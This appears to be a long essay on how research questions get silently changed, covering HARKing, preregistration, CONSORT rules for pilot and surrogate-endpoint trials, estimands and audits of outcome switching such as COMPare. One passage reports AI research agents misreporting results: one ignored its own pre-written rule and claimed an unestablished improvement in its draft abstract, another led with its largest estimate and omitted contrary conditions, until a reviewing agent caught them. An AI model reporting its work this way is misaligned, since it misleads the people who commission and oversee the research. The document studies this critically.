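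### Does the history of a question matter?

All three criteria assume that readers should know what the original question was. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this, and their case comes from a long dispute about HARKing, or "hypothesising after the results are known". *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) introduced the term and defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand.

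Rubin's 2017 article gives the example of a researcher who expects that expressing prejudice will raise people's self-esteem. In her experiment, she finds that it lowers self-esteem. She then writes that she had predicted a fall, without mentioning her first hypothesis.

Kerr listed twelve possible harms of this practice. The main one is that the same data can't both suggest a hypothesis and independently confirm it. If the fall in self-esteem was a fluke, the researcher has built a theory to explain a fluke. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out that Kerr worried that HARKing turns flukes into theory, not that it produces more of them. He thought that openly saying a hypothesis came after the results at least warns readers of this danger. He also objected that readers never hear about the idea that failed.

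Critics of HARKing compare it to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Rubin replies with a version in which the man brushes the dust off the wall and finds his bullet inside a target that somebody else painted years ago. He learned about the target after he fired, but the shot didn't affect where it was, so the hit counts. On this view, a hypothesis needs to be independent of the data, and its timing is only a rough guide to whether it is.

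In 2017 Rubin defended researchers who find an old hypothesis in the literature after seeing their results, but said they should always disclose a hypothesis they had newly made up. He has since revised that view. In the 2022 article he imagines a study in which students who eat an apple a day end up in a better mood. Looking for an explanation, the researcher finds an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood and existing evidence that apples contain it, and deduces that apples should improve mood.

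Readers can judge that deduction without looking at her result, and then add the result as new evidence. They reach the same conclusion whether she thought of the hypothesis before or after the study. They can also see whether her theory is vague or contrived. Rubin concludes that the timing of a hypothesis is usually uninformative, and that a researcher who conceals it is not necessarily acting unethically.

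Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues (2020) make a related case against preregistration in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that what we can learn from a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that preregistration does little to fix a weak match. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, blame psychology's failed replications more on theories flexible enough to explain anything than on a blurred line between exploring and confirming. Mohseni, in an article also titled *HARKing*, argues that the practice can make findings more reliable when the hypotheses researchers choose after seeing data are more likely to be true than the ones they choose before.

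Defenders of preregistration mostly make modest claims for it. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* argues that it reduces "unnoticed flexibility" and so helps readers see which parts of a study the researchers had planned. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an early version of Szollosi and colleagues' article, defends it as harm reduction.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, concedes that preregistration may help readers judge how severe a test is in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense. A severe test, in this sense, is one that would probably not confirm a false hypothesis. He thinks the benefit disappears once researchers may deviate from their plans. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper accepted for a 2026 conference, argues that preregistration makes it harder to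 suppress null findings or to try one analysis after another until something is significant, but leaves the incentives of science unchanged.

Rubin is right that a bad argument doesn't become good because of when it was made. But readers see only the argument the researcher chose to show them. If the apple-eaters had been gloomier, she might have found an equally respectable theory about sugar and mood, and her introduction would have been just as persuasive. Readers can allow for this if they know she looked for a theory after seeing the result. Rubin would answer that good reviewers already know the rival theories, but not all reviewers do.

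### The reader and the commissioner

Even if Rubin is right, his argument applies only to the reader of a scientific paper. A fifth report on the honesty study could have the same accurate title as the second and a well-argued introduction on why short tasks are interesting, yet never mention that the company asked about anything else.

A journal reader loses nothing, because the report makes a clear claim and supports it. The head of safety receives the same document in reply to her request, and it's natural for her to take it as the answer. If she reads closely, she may notice the gap, but she still won't know whether the team tried the large model, forgot about it or plans to test it next month.

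Rubin's rule about omissions doesn't help her either. It lets a researcher drop a hypothesis that is unrelated to the conclusions and weakly tested. When a team changes its question, its conclusions change too, and the original question may be unrelated to them. If the team never tested the original question, it has no strong test to report. A more complete substitution therefore satisfies both conditions more easily.

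Rubin was asking what harms science, and this case may not harm it, so this is hardly a mistake on his part. In the 2022 article he writes that we should care about testing hypotheses rather than testing researchers. A commissioner has to care about both, because she needs to know whether the team did what she asked.

The literature on HARKing contains a hint of this. Rubin reports that Vancouver, another author who defends some HARKing, made an exception for studies of whether a predictor is valid and possibly for studies of interventions. In such studies, somebody usually wants to know whether a particular test or treatment works. A hospital that asks about one drug has little use for even an excellent paper about another. The company's honesty training is also an intervention.

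The head of safety could compare the title with the question she has on file, which helps if she reads carefully and the title is honest. It doesn't help a regulator or a customer who gets the report a year later and never saw the request. So Rubin's argument weakens the case for telling every reader when a hypothesis was formed, but not the case for telling a commissioner what happened to her question.

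### Who may change the question

In the second report, the team openly explains that it cut the large model and the long tasks in the second week. The head of safety learns this only after the work is finished and the money is spent. If the team had asked her in the second week, she might have found more computing time or cancelled the project. The team didn't deceive her, but it made a decision that she should have made.

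This suggests a fourth criterion, authority. A change meets it if the commissioner, or someone acting for her, agreed to it before the work went ahead. She can also agree in the task specification, for example by allowing the team to use two-hour tasks if longer ones prove too expensive.

Authorisation is a poor guide to silent substitution. The commissioner might approve the small study, and the marketing department might then publish it under the broad title. The team had permission for everything it did, but customers still believe something false. It makes more sense to treat an unauthorised change as a separate fault, a breach of instructions. Requiring the team to ask also has a useful side effect, because the commissioner hears about a change while she can do something about it.

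AI research agents can differ greatly in how much authority they have. In the study by Lee and colleagues, scientists fixed the question and let the agents choose only within a design space. Fujimura's agents had authority over the question itself. A person described the area in a sentence or two as societal problems that can be studied with open data. An agent running on gpt-6.1-sol then wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions per run, got a critique from a second model, chose a question within 33 to 72 minutes and carried out the study. In five runs, people gave it no research advice.

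The target question in such a case is the one the agent wrote into its plan before the experiments, but an agent can depart from that too. In the last run, the agent asked whether adding embeddings, which are satellite data condensed into lists of numbers, to data on terrain, surface water and drainage improves the matching of similar wetlands. It planned control tests with shuffled embeddings and wrote a rule in advance for qualifying its claim. The shuffled embeddings changed the result as much as the real ones, but the agent reported the improvement in the abstract of its draft and ignored the rule.

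A reviewing agent built on a different company's model, with access to the full records, caught this. The revised paper states that an improvement due to the embeddings "was not established". In another run, the draft abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every draft, so its main complaints were about what the agents claimed.

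Fujimura also changed the study's plan, which had called for five runs after a pilot. After three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and skip the last run. The abstract mentions this change, and the text adds that the pilot's result was already known, so readers can see that one of the five successes was certain before it was counted. Five runs with one research model, judged only by other AI models, are too few to show how often agents depart from their own plans.

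The agents were free to choose their own questions, and they chose partly for feasibility. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite embeddings, and in 19 of 20 outside reviews, AI reviewers judged that the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. This isn't silent substitution, because nobody had set a question to be replaced. Still, a funder who hoped for help with societal problems would get work on the problems that happen to have good open data. The agents did record the questions they rejected, with reasons. One of these, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, had the second-highest score in its run, but the agent dropped it because it couldn't get access to the software.

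### Sorting a case

The following questions sort most cases if one takes them in order:

1. What was the target question, and where did somebody write it down? If an agent chose the question, look in the plan it wrote before the experiments. With no record at all, there is nothing to compare the report with.
2. Does the study answer that question, either directly or through a further step that the researcher can prove and has taken? If so, there is no substitution.
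3. Could knowing about the difference change what the commissioner or another reader concludes or does? If it clearly couldn't, the researcher may leave it out.
4. Does the title, the summary or the reply to the commissioner present the result as an answer to the target question? A report delivered in response to a commission does this by default unless it contains a correction. If the report nowhere explains the change, this is silent substitution. If the explanation is there but the headline contradicts it, the headline is an overclaim and needs correcting.
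5. Does the report explain what changed, when and why, and whether the target question is open or withdrawn? If so, it is a disclosed narrowing or an honest pilot. If not, the disclosure is incomplete.
6. Does the report state how far the result bears on the target question, or admit that nobody knows? If it does neither, the commissioner should ask before she acts on it.
7. Did the researcher have permission to make the change? If not, that is a breach of instructions, however honest the report.

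## What written research rules require when a study is simplified or changed

Medical researchers have had written rules on some of these questions since 1996, when the first CONSORT statement (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) appeared. CONSORT is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment, should contain. A companion checklist, SPIRIT, covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before the trial begins.

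Two items in the 2010 version of CONSORT require researchers to report, with reasons, important changes to their methods after the trial began and any changes to the outcomes they measured. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) kept this requirement and extended it to analyses that nobody had planned in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the principle behind such items: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The items don't forbid changes, so a team can follow the checklist fully and still have swapped its question for an easier one, though readers will be able to find out about the swap.

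The main checklist is written for trials that test whether a treatment works. Pilot trials and trials that rely on a proxy have their own extensions.

### Pilot trials

Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, adapted the checklist for randomised pilot and feasibility trials. They define a pilot trial as a small-scale run of a future main trial, or of part of it. The title should include the word "pilot" or "feasibility", and the introduction has to explain what the main trial is for and what the researchers still need to learn before they can run it. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* describes how some researchers had instead called studies pilots because they were small or took place in a single centre, with no clear intention of going on to a main study.

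A pilot's aims should concern feasibility. For example, a team testing nutritional support in care homes wanted to know how many homes would take part and how many residents would remain in the study after six months. Eldridge and colleagues want the full list of aims in the report itself. One of their examples is a trial of lifestyle advice on two hospital wards in Leeds. Its protocol listed seven numerical objectives, but the published report condensed them into a few lines and referred readers to the protocol. Readers with only the report could not easily check whether the team had done what it set out to do.

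Researchers should also report any criteria they set in advance for going on to the main trial. One pilot tested a programme to help family doctors and patients decide together about antibiotics. Its criteria included getting at least 50% of the contacted practices to join and at least 70% of the recruited doctors to attend all three workshops. Only 24% of the practices joined, but the team still concluded that a large trial was feasible and that it had been too confident in choosing 50%.

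Eldridge and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend treating the criteria as guidelines, partly because a small study can miss a threshold by chance. This seems rather lenient, since a team that can reinterpret its own threshold after missing it has not committed itself to much. Still, the 50% threshold is published, so readers can disagree with the team's interpretation. Eldridge and colleagues also suggest asking people outside the team, such as a steering committee, to help with the decision.

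They are stricter about claims that the treatment works, and advise against testing for effectiveness in a pilot. Researchers who report a difference between the groups should give a confidence interval and leave out the P value. The Leeds trial shows why. After three months, 75% of the patients who got individual advice had started to change their habits, against 68% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.52, so the data were compatible with anything from nearly halving the odds of a change to more than tripling them.

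A pilot may look for early signs of an effect, for example through a surrogate endpoint, if the team says so and recruits enough patients for the test. In the invented pilot of honesty training, the team would go on to the large model if the rate of false claims fell by at least half. Under these rules, the team should have chosen that threshold before it saw the results, and should describe the fall in false claims as a sign of potential effectiveness. It would also have to end by stating whether the main study will go ahead as planned, with changes, or not at all.

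### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started with a pilot study in 1982. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, 500 patients took one of four drugs or a placebo. The pilot showed that researchers could recruit patients, adjust their doses and get them to keep taking the pills. It was too small to show whether any drug affected deaths, so the institute funded a trial large enough to find out.

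That trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. All patients first took a drug openly, and only those whose heartbeat improved went on to the next phase. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* gives the threshold as at least 80% fewer extra beats and 90% fewer short runs of rapid beats. These patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The proxy had already improved in every patient who entered the randomised phase, so the only open question was whether they would live longer on the drug.

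In April 1989 the investigators withdrew two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying on them. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

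The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but changed which patients they studied. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they wanted patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, so they enrolled people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack, where the first trial had accepted anyone up to two years after one. They called the altered trial CAST-II, which made the change easy to notice. They stopped it early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

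Even a trial that measures deaths answers a limited question. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the warning against giving flecainide to certain heart-attack survivors was justified, but that doctors then extended it to other heart diseases, such as heart muscle disorders, without direct evidence. If that is right, doctors applied a result about one group of patients to many others, and this time the substitution made them more cautious.

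### Rules for surrogate endpoints

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, wrote the extension for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. They call the outcome that patients and doctors care about the target outcome. Of their eleven items, these matter most for telling a simplification from a substitution:

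- In both the abstract and the introduction, researchers state that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the target outcome it replaces.
- In the methods, they explain why they used a surrogate and give the evidence, or admit the lack of evidence, that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population.
- In the discussion, they interpret the result in the light of that evidence, comment on whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms, and state what plans they have for checking the target outcome.

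The first item would catch the broad title with an honest explanation buried underneath.

Manyara and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence for a surrogate outcome. The first is an association between individuals, in which patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the target outcome. The second is an association between trials, in which treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the target outcome more. A valid surrogate needs both. Extra heartbeats had the first, because patients who had them were at higher risk, but suppressing them with encainide or flecainide raised the death rate.

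Two examples from Manyara and colleagues show what a good justification requires. One trial measured a hormone, and its report cited observational studies in which patients with high levels of the hormone died more often. Manyara and colleagues consider this inadequate because it is only the first kind of evidence. The other trial measured blood pressure. An analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants had found that larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with fewer strokes and deaths, but this trial tested a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys. Manyara and colleagues therefore wrote a model paragraph that cites the drug trials and says the link may not hold for the procedure.

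Such admissions are often necessary. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which, for 52% of surrogates, the treatment's effect on the surrogate correlated weakly (0.7 or less) with its effect on survival.

The size of the effect on the surrogate also matters. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts any benefit on the target outcome. If a trial finds a statistically significant improvement below this threshold, it has shown that the treatment changes the surrogate, but researchers still have no grounds for predicting that patients will benefit.

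Manyara and colleagues recommend also measuring the target outcome, even in a trial too small to give a conclusive result on it. In the BELLINI trial of venetoclax for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, patients on the drug went longer before their disease got worse, but more of them died. The investigators discovered the higher death rate because they had recorded survival as a secondary outcome.

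*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* contains similar items for the protocol. It also requires researchers to state which other surrogates they considered and why they chose this one, which the checklist for finished reports does not. A choice recorded before the results can't depend on which surrogate improved. Both checklists also include an item on whether researchers told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would measure a surrogate. The checklist teams could not find a published trial or protocol that did this well, so they made up an example.

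These are rules about reporting. A team may use a surrogate with no evidence behind it and still comply, provided that it says, where readers will see it, that it doesn't know how the surrogate relates to the original question.

### Stating the exact question

Researchers can measure the target outcome itself and still leave the question vague if they don't specify how to count patients who stop taking the drug or add another one. The main rules on this are in the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as ICH E9(R1). Drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards through the council.

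An estimand is a precise statement of the quantity a study is meant to estimate. Under E9(R1) it has five attributes: the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured in each patient, how intercurrent events are handled, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference between two percentages. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect either what a measurement means or whether it exists. ECRIN's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) explains that the aim is to describe the treatment's effect clearly enough to inform the decisions of patients, prescribers and regulators.

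A hypothetical trial shows how much the fourth attribute can matter. Two hundred people with chronic pain take either a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Anyone whose pain becomes too bad may also take a standard "rescue" painkiller.

| | New drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Took the rescue painkiller | 20 | 50 |
| Took it and were free of pain at 12 weeks | 15 | 35 |
| Did not take it and were free of pain at 12 weeks | 40 | 18 |

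One analysis counts everyone who is free of pain, with or without the painkiller. That gives 15 + 40 = 55% on the drug and 35 + 18 = 53% on placebo, a difference of 2 percentage points. A second analysis counts anyone who needed the painkiller as a failure, which gives 40% and 18%, a difference of 22 points. In E9(R1) terms, the first analysis follows a treatment-policy strategy and the second a composite-variable strategy.

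Both analyses are correct. A health service that already has the painkiller and only wants fewer people in pain learns from the first that the new drug adds almost nothing. A doctor who wants to spare her patients the painkiller's side effects learns from the second that the new drug helps a good deal. If the health service had commissioned the trial and received only the 22-point result, under the title "New drug relieves chronic pain", it would have received an answer to the doctor's question instead of its own. Patients who dropped out caused the same difficulty in Hand's trial of two ulcer drugs.

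ECA's *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process*, a trade summary of an earlier draft, explains that researchers should choose the estimand before the statistical method, so that the method does not determine the scientific question. This is close to Hand's complaint about mathematically tractable alternatives. If researchers later change the estimand, they have to amend the protocol, according to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*. In December 2025, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues listed topics in the guideline that still need clarifying in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*.

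In sociology, Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart proposed in "What Is Your Estimand?" (2021) that researchers state two estimands. The theoretical estimand is the quantity that the theory or decision is about, for a stated population. It may involve things that nobody can observe, such as what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. The empirical estimand involves only observable data. The researcher then has to state the assumptions that connect the two before choosing an estimation method.

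In the honesty study, the theoretical estimand is the average effect of the training on whether the large model makes a false claim in a multi-day task. The empirical estimand is the change in the share of the small model's final messages that contradict its record, over ten-minute tasks. Writing them side by side makes them hard to confuse and lets the head of safety see that the link between them depends on assumptions about model size and task length.

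### When the plan changes

Psychologists have the strictest rule against changing the question, in a type of article called a Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Reviewers assess the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the result, whatever it is, as long as the researchers keep to the plan. Under the usual terms, they may not rewrite their hypotheses afterwards and must consult the editor before changing the procedure. They can add unplanned analyses in a separate section labelled exploratory.

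This comes closer than a reporting checklist to enforcing preservation and authority, with the editor in the commissioner's role. Similarly, SPIRIT requires a clinical trial protocol to explain how the researchers will tell ethics committees, regulators, registries and others about important changes.

An ordinary preregistration has no such gatekeeper. *Update your preregistration*, the guidance for the psychology archive PsychArchives, lets researchers file a new version until they get access to the data, and the old version stays on record. After that, they report any deviations, which the guidance describes as normal, when they submit the paper.

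Some deviations improve a study. In *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens explains how to judge deviations in five situations: unforeseen events, errors in the preregistration, missing information, false statistical assumptions, and false auxiliary hypotheses (supporting assumptions, such as that a questionnaire measures what it should). In each case, the researcher assesses how the deviation affects the severity of the test, in Mayo's sense, and the validity of the conclusion.

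Suppose the honesty team preregistered an analysis that treats its 200 tasks as independent, then discovers that the dataset contains only 40 different tasks, each appearing five times, and that the model always behaves identically on all five copies. The planned formula makes the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance, too small by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24. A result normally has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. With this formula, 1.96 / 2.24 ≈ 0.88 true standard errors would be enough, and chance alone produces a result that large about 38% of the time.

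If the team follows its plan, it runs a 38% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. If it deviates and analyses the 40 different tasks, the risk returns to about 5% and the test is more severe. Dropping ten awkward tasks because the result looks better without them would also be a deviation, but it would make the test less severe. The number of deviations is therefore a poor measure of a study's quality.

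*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a standard template for reporting deviations from a study's plan, because psychologists often leave them out or report them haphazardly. For each deviation, researchers give the plan's original wording, what they did instead, the reason, and when they made the change relative to seeing the data. They also state how the change should affect a reader's interpretation of the study.

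Lakens's test works best when the claim stays the same. The team with the duplicated tasks was still asking whether the training reduces false claims by the small model. A team that moves from the large model to the small one has a different claim, and even a severe test of the new claim may provide little evidence about the old one. Estimands let a researcher see whether she has changed the question or only her method of answering it.

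### Research without a fixed protocol

Most of these rules depend on a dated plan. Researchers can't report a deviation from a protocol they never wrote, or show that they met a progression criterion they never set. Registered Reports fit exploratory work worst, because reviewers have to approve the analysis before anybody has seen the data. The PsychArchives option of filing a new version does little for a researcher who starts by looking through an existing dataset, since she has had access to the data from the first day. If she wrote a rough plan, she could make a table of deviations, but it might list nearly every decision she made and hide the two or three that mattered.

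The usual advice is to label exploratory work as exploratory. Center for Open Science's *Preregistration plan not prison* calls both exploration and confirmation vital to science and warns only against confusing them. Labelling can be difficult because, as Rubin (2025) points out, the distinction has no agreed formal definition in statistical theory or the philosophy of science. The label also covers only the status of the evidence, so the head of safety still wouldn't learn from it what happened to her question. The rules on estimands wouldn't oblige anyone to tell her either, because, according to ECA's summary, regulators don't require an estimand for an exploratory objective.

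The pilot-trial rules are more flexible. Eldridge and colleagues regard pilots as exploratory and think researchers should be free to change their methods when a problem appears, provided they document each change and the reason for it. In one of their examples, a team compared early surgery with standard care. After 11 patients, it noticed that patients in the standard group were also getting early surgery, because the study had sped up everyone's medical checks. The team started assigning patients to groups before the checks, so that only the early-surgery group got the fast ones, and explained the change in its report.

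Several other duties don't require a protocol. Even a researcher who made up her method as she went along can name the proxy and the target outcome, give the evidence that connects them, and say whether anyone plans to measure the target. She does need a record of the target question, but that is much easier to write in advance than an analysis plan. A research agent that chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last one can't preregister its analyses, but it usually has the question in its task specification before it starts.

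## Audits of how often human researchers change the question unannounced

When a team files a plan and later publishes a report, anyone can compare the two. Auditors of clinical trials have done this for more than twenty years. They list the plan's outcomes, which are what the researchers intended to measure and compare between groups, and look for each one in the report. A trial usually has one or two primary outcomes, which largely decide whether the treatment counts as a success, and a longer list of secondary ones. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a recent literature review, uses the term "outcome switching" when researchers drop or add a primary outcome, swap it with a secondary one, or change when it is measured.

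An outcome is only part of a research question, but it is the easiest part to check. Many auditors count changes that hardly affect the question, such as moving a pain questionnaire from week 12 to week 10, along with those that do change it, such as reporting blood pressure when the plan was to count strokes.

The count also depends on which version of the plan the auditors use. Researchers can edit a registry entry while the trial is running, and auditors who compare the paper with the last version miss every earlier change. Audits also differ in how they treat declared changes. CONSORT allows changes that the report declares, so a count of silent substitutions should leave them out, but some audits count every difference.

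### Recent counts

The most useful recent audit covers interrupted time series studies, which track something like hospital admissions for years before and after a new policy and look for a break in the trend. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* compared 42 of these studies with their protocols. In 31 of them (74%), at least one outcome differed. Of 388 outcomes, 132 were in the protocol but missing from the results, 55 were in the results but not in the protocol, and 15 had switched between primary and secondary.

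This audit also found that researchers gave a reason for 56 of the 202 discrepant outcomes (28%), all in 11 studies. The other 20 studies with discrepancies contained no explanations. No researchers gave a reason for moving an outcome between primary and secondary, the change most likely to affect what the study appears to be about.

Primary outcomes change less often than secondary ones. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, the primary outcomes differed between registry and publication in 8 of 45 trials (18%) and the secondary outcomes in 30 (67%). The auditors used the final registry update, so these figures exclude changes the researchers had already made in the registry.

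Many trials have no preregistered plan to compare with the published report. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, only 13 of which were registered before they began. Four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered one in the registry. For the other 81 trials, people outside the team cannot use a registry to check what the original question was.

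### The older audits

The recent audits are small or confined to one specialty, so most of the evidence still comes from older ones. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared 122 published articles from 102 trials with the trials' confidential protocols, including any amendments. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the protocols in 1994–1995.

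Of these trials, 82 had a defined primary outcome, and 51 of those (62%) had a major discrepancy. Researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a lesser outcome in 12, and introduced a primary outcome that the protocol never mentioned in 11. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies. None of the articles acknowledged the change.

Of the 51 trials, 16 had discrepancies that favoured significant primary outcomes, 14 had discrepancies that favoured nonsignificant ones, and 11 were mixed. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell for the remaining 10. They suggest several innocent explanations, such as a measurement that proved impossible or new evidence that an outcome was unreliable, though some of the researchers were probably hunting for significant results. Some protocols had never named a primary outcome.

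They found clearer bias in how completely articles reported outcomes. The odds that an article gave full data on an efficacy outcome were 2.4 times as high if the outcome was significant. For example, if articles fully reported 50% of nonsignificant efficacy outcomes, they would fully report 71% of significant ones.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether their trials had unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 trials. Researchers' own reports therefore seem to be a poor substitute for checking the documents.

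From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, checked 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that appeared in 2008. Only 147 were adequately registered, and in 46 of those (31%) the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. The auditors could determine the effect of the change in 23 trials, and in 19 it favoured a significant result. This is much stronger evidence of selective reporting than the Danish figures, though it comes from half of the discrepant trials.

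Ewart, Lausen and Millian (2009), in *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, counted only changes that the trial's report did not disclose. They found such changes to a primary outcome in 34 of 110 trials (31%) and to a secondary outcome in 77 (70%). In a 2015 review of 27 such audits, the median rate of discrepancies in primary outcomes was also 31%, with the middle half of the audits ranging from 17% to 45%.

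### COMPare

These auditors published their counts but did not try to correct the individual papers. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), a group based mainly in Oxford, tried to do both. In *COMPare*, they checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing its rules. The group looked for a protocol from before the trial began and, if there was none, used the registry entry from before that date. They scored a changed outcome as correct if the report declared the change. Each trial took one to seven hours to assess, and at least three people checked it.

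Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies, and the group sent the journal a letter about each one. A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. In 13 trials (19%), at least one planned primary outcome was missing altogether. Reports contained an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes that the researchers had not flagged as new.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
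|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but refused every letter it received. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* figure is based on only four outcomes.

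COMPare also changed its own plan, and the paper reports the changes. The project dropped its intention to send journals corrected tables and, at the end, added two outcomes, including the number of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome.

### The editors' defence

The editors of *Annals* wrote the fullest reply. In their experience, planned outcomes can be poor or wrong, and they sometimes required authors to improve on the plan. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Their reasons for departing from a plan included requests from ethics boards or peer reviewers, low enrolment, failed data collection and better statistical methods. They worried that COMPare would label responsible researchers as suspects.

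In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, Goldacre (2016) answered that he too regarded such changes as normal, and denied that COMPare treated them as evidence of misconduct. COMPare gave full marks to any trial that switched outcomes and explained the switch. Readers need the explanation partly because the meaning of a P value depends on how many analyses the researchers tried.

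So both sides accepted that a change can be proper. They disagreed about whether an editor who is satisfied with the reason for a change may withhold that reason from readers. COMPare has the much stronger position. A good reason can be printed in one sentence, and the *Annals* editors themselves said they asked authors to describe major differences between registry and protocol.

The editors had a stronger case on which plan should count. They relied mainly on protocols, because registry entries are often vague or out of date. In one disputed trial, on neck pain, the registry entry gave the primary outcome as pain at 3, 6 and 12 months, but a protocol published later and the paper itself both specified 12 months. The editors pointed out that this protocol had appeared two years before the results. Goldacre replied that it had appeared more than a year after the trial began, so it could not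 show what the researchers had planned at the start.

The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, made a similar defence. They said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have chosen an outcome because it made a drug look good, and a plan from that date protects against this bias nearly as well as one made at the start of the trial. Researchers still have a duty to tell readers about a change, though. COMPare also found different sets of "pre-specified" outcomes for this trial in documents of about the same date, and when several plans are on file, a report has a good chance of matching one of them.

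The hardest case was a trial whose registered primary outcome was just "glycaemic control". COMPare took this to mean HbA1c, the usual measure of average blood sugar over a few months. The paper reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no significant change. Its primary outcomes were fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, and both were significant. The editors said the researchers had merely defined glycaemic control differently from COMPare. Goldacre thought the paper's two primary outcomes were less credible interpretations of the term than HbA1c.

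He may well be right, but the registry entry can't prove it. When a question is this vague, researchers can choose its meaning after they see the results, and an auditor can't show that they did. COMPare sensibly suggests that in such cases the paper should state that the outcome was inadequately specified originally.

The *New England Journal* told COMPare that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. COMPare answered that the papers had space for many unplanned outcomes, and that comparing the documents takes hours.

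The journal also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One concerned a planned outcome called SVR4. The editors said the paper reported it, because a table showed how many patients had no detectable virus at week 4. But the treatment lasted 12 weeks, and SVR4 means no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ends. The editors had mistaken a measure of whether the drug suppressed the virus during treatment for a measure of whether the virus stayed away afterwards.

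*JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. They also complained that COMPare's letters were repetitive and gave too little detail. COMPare then listed every misreported outcome in its letters to the journal, but the editors still published none of the letters.

### A change that turned out to be reasonable

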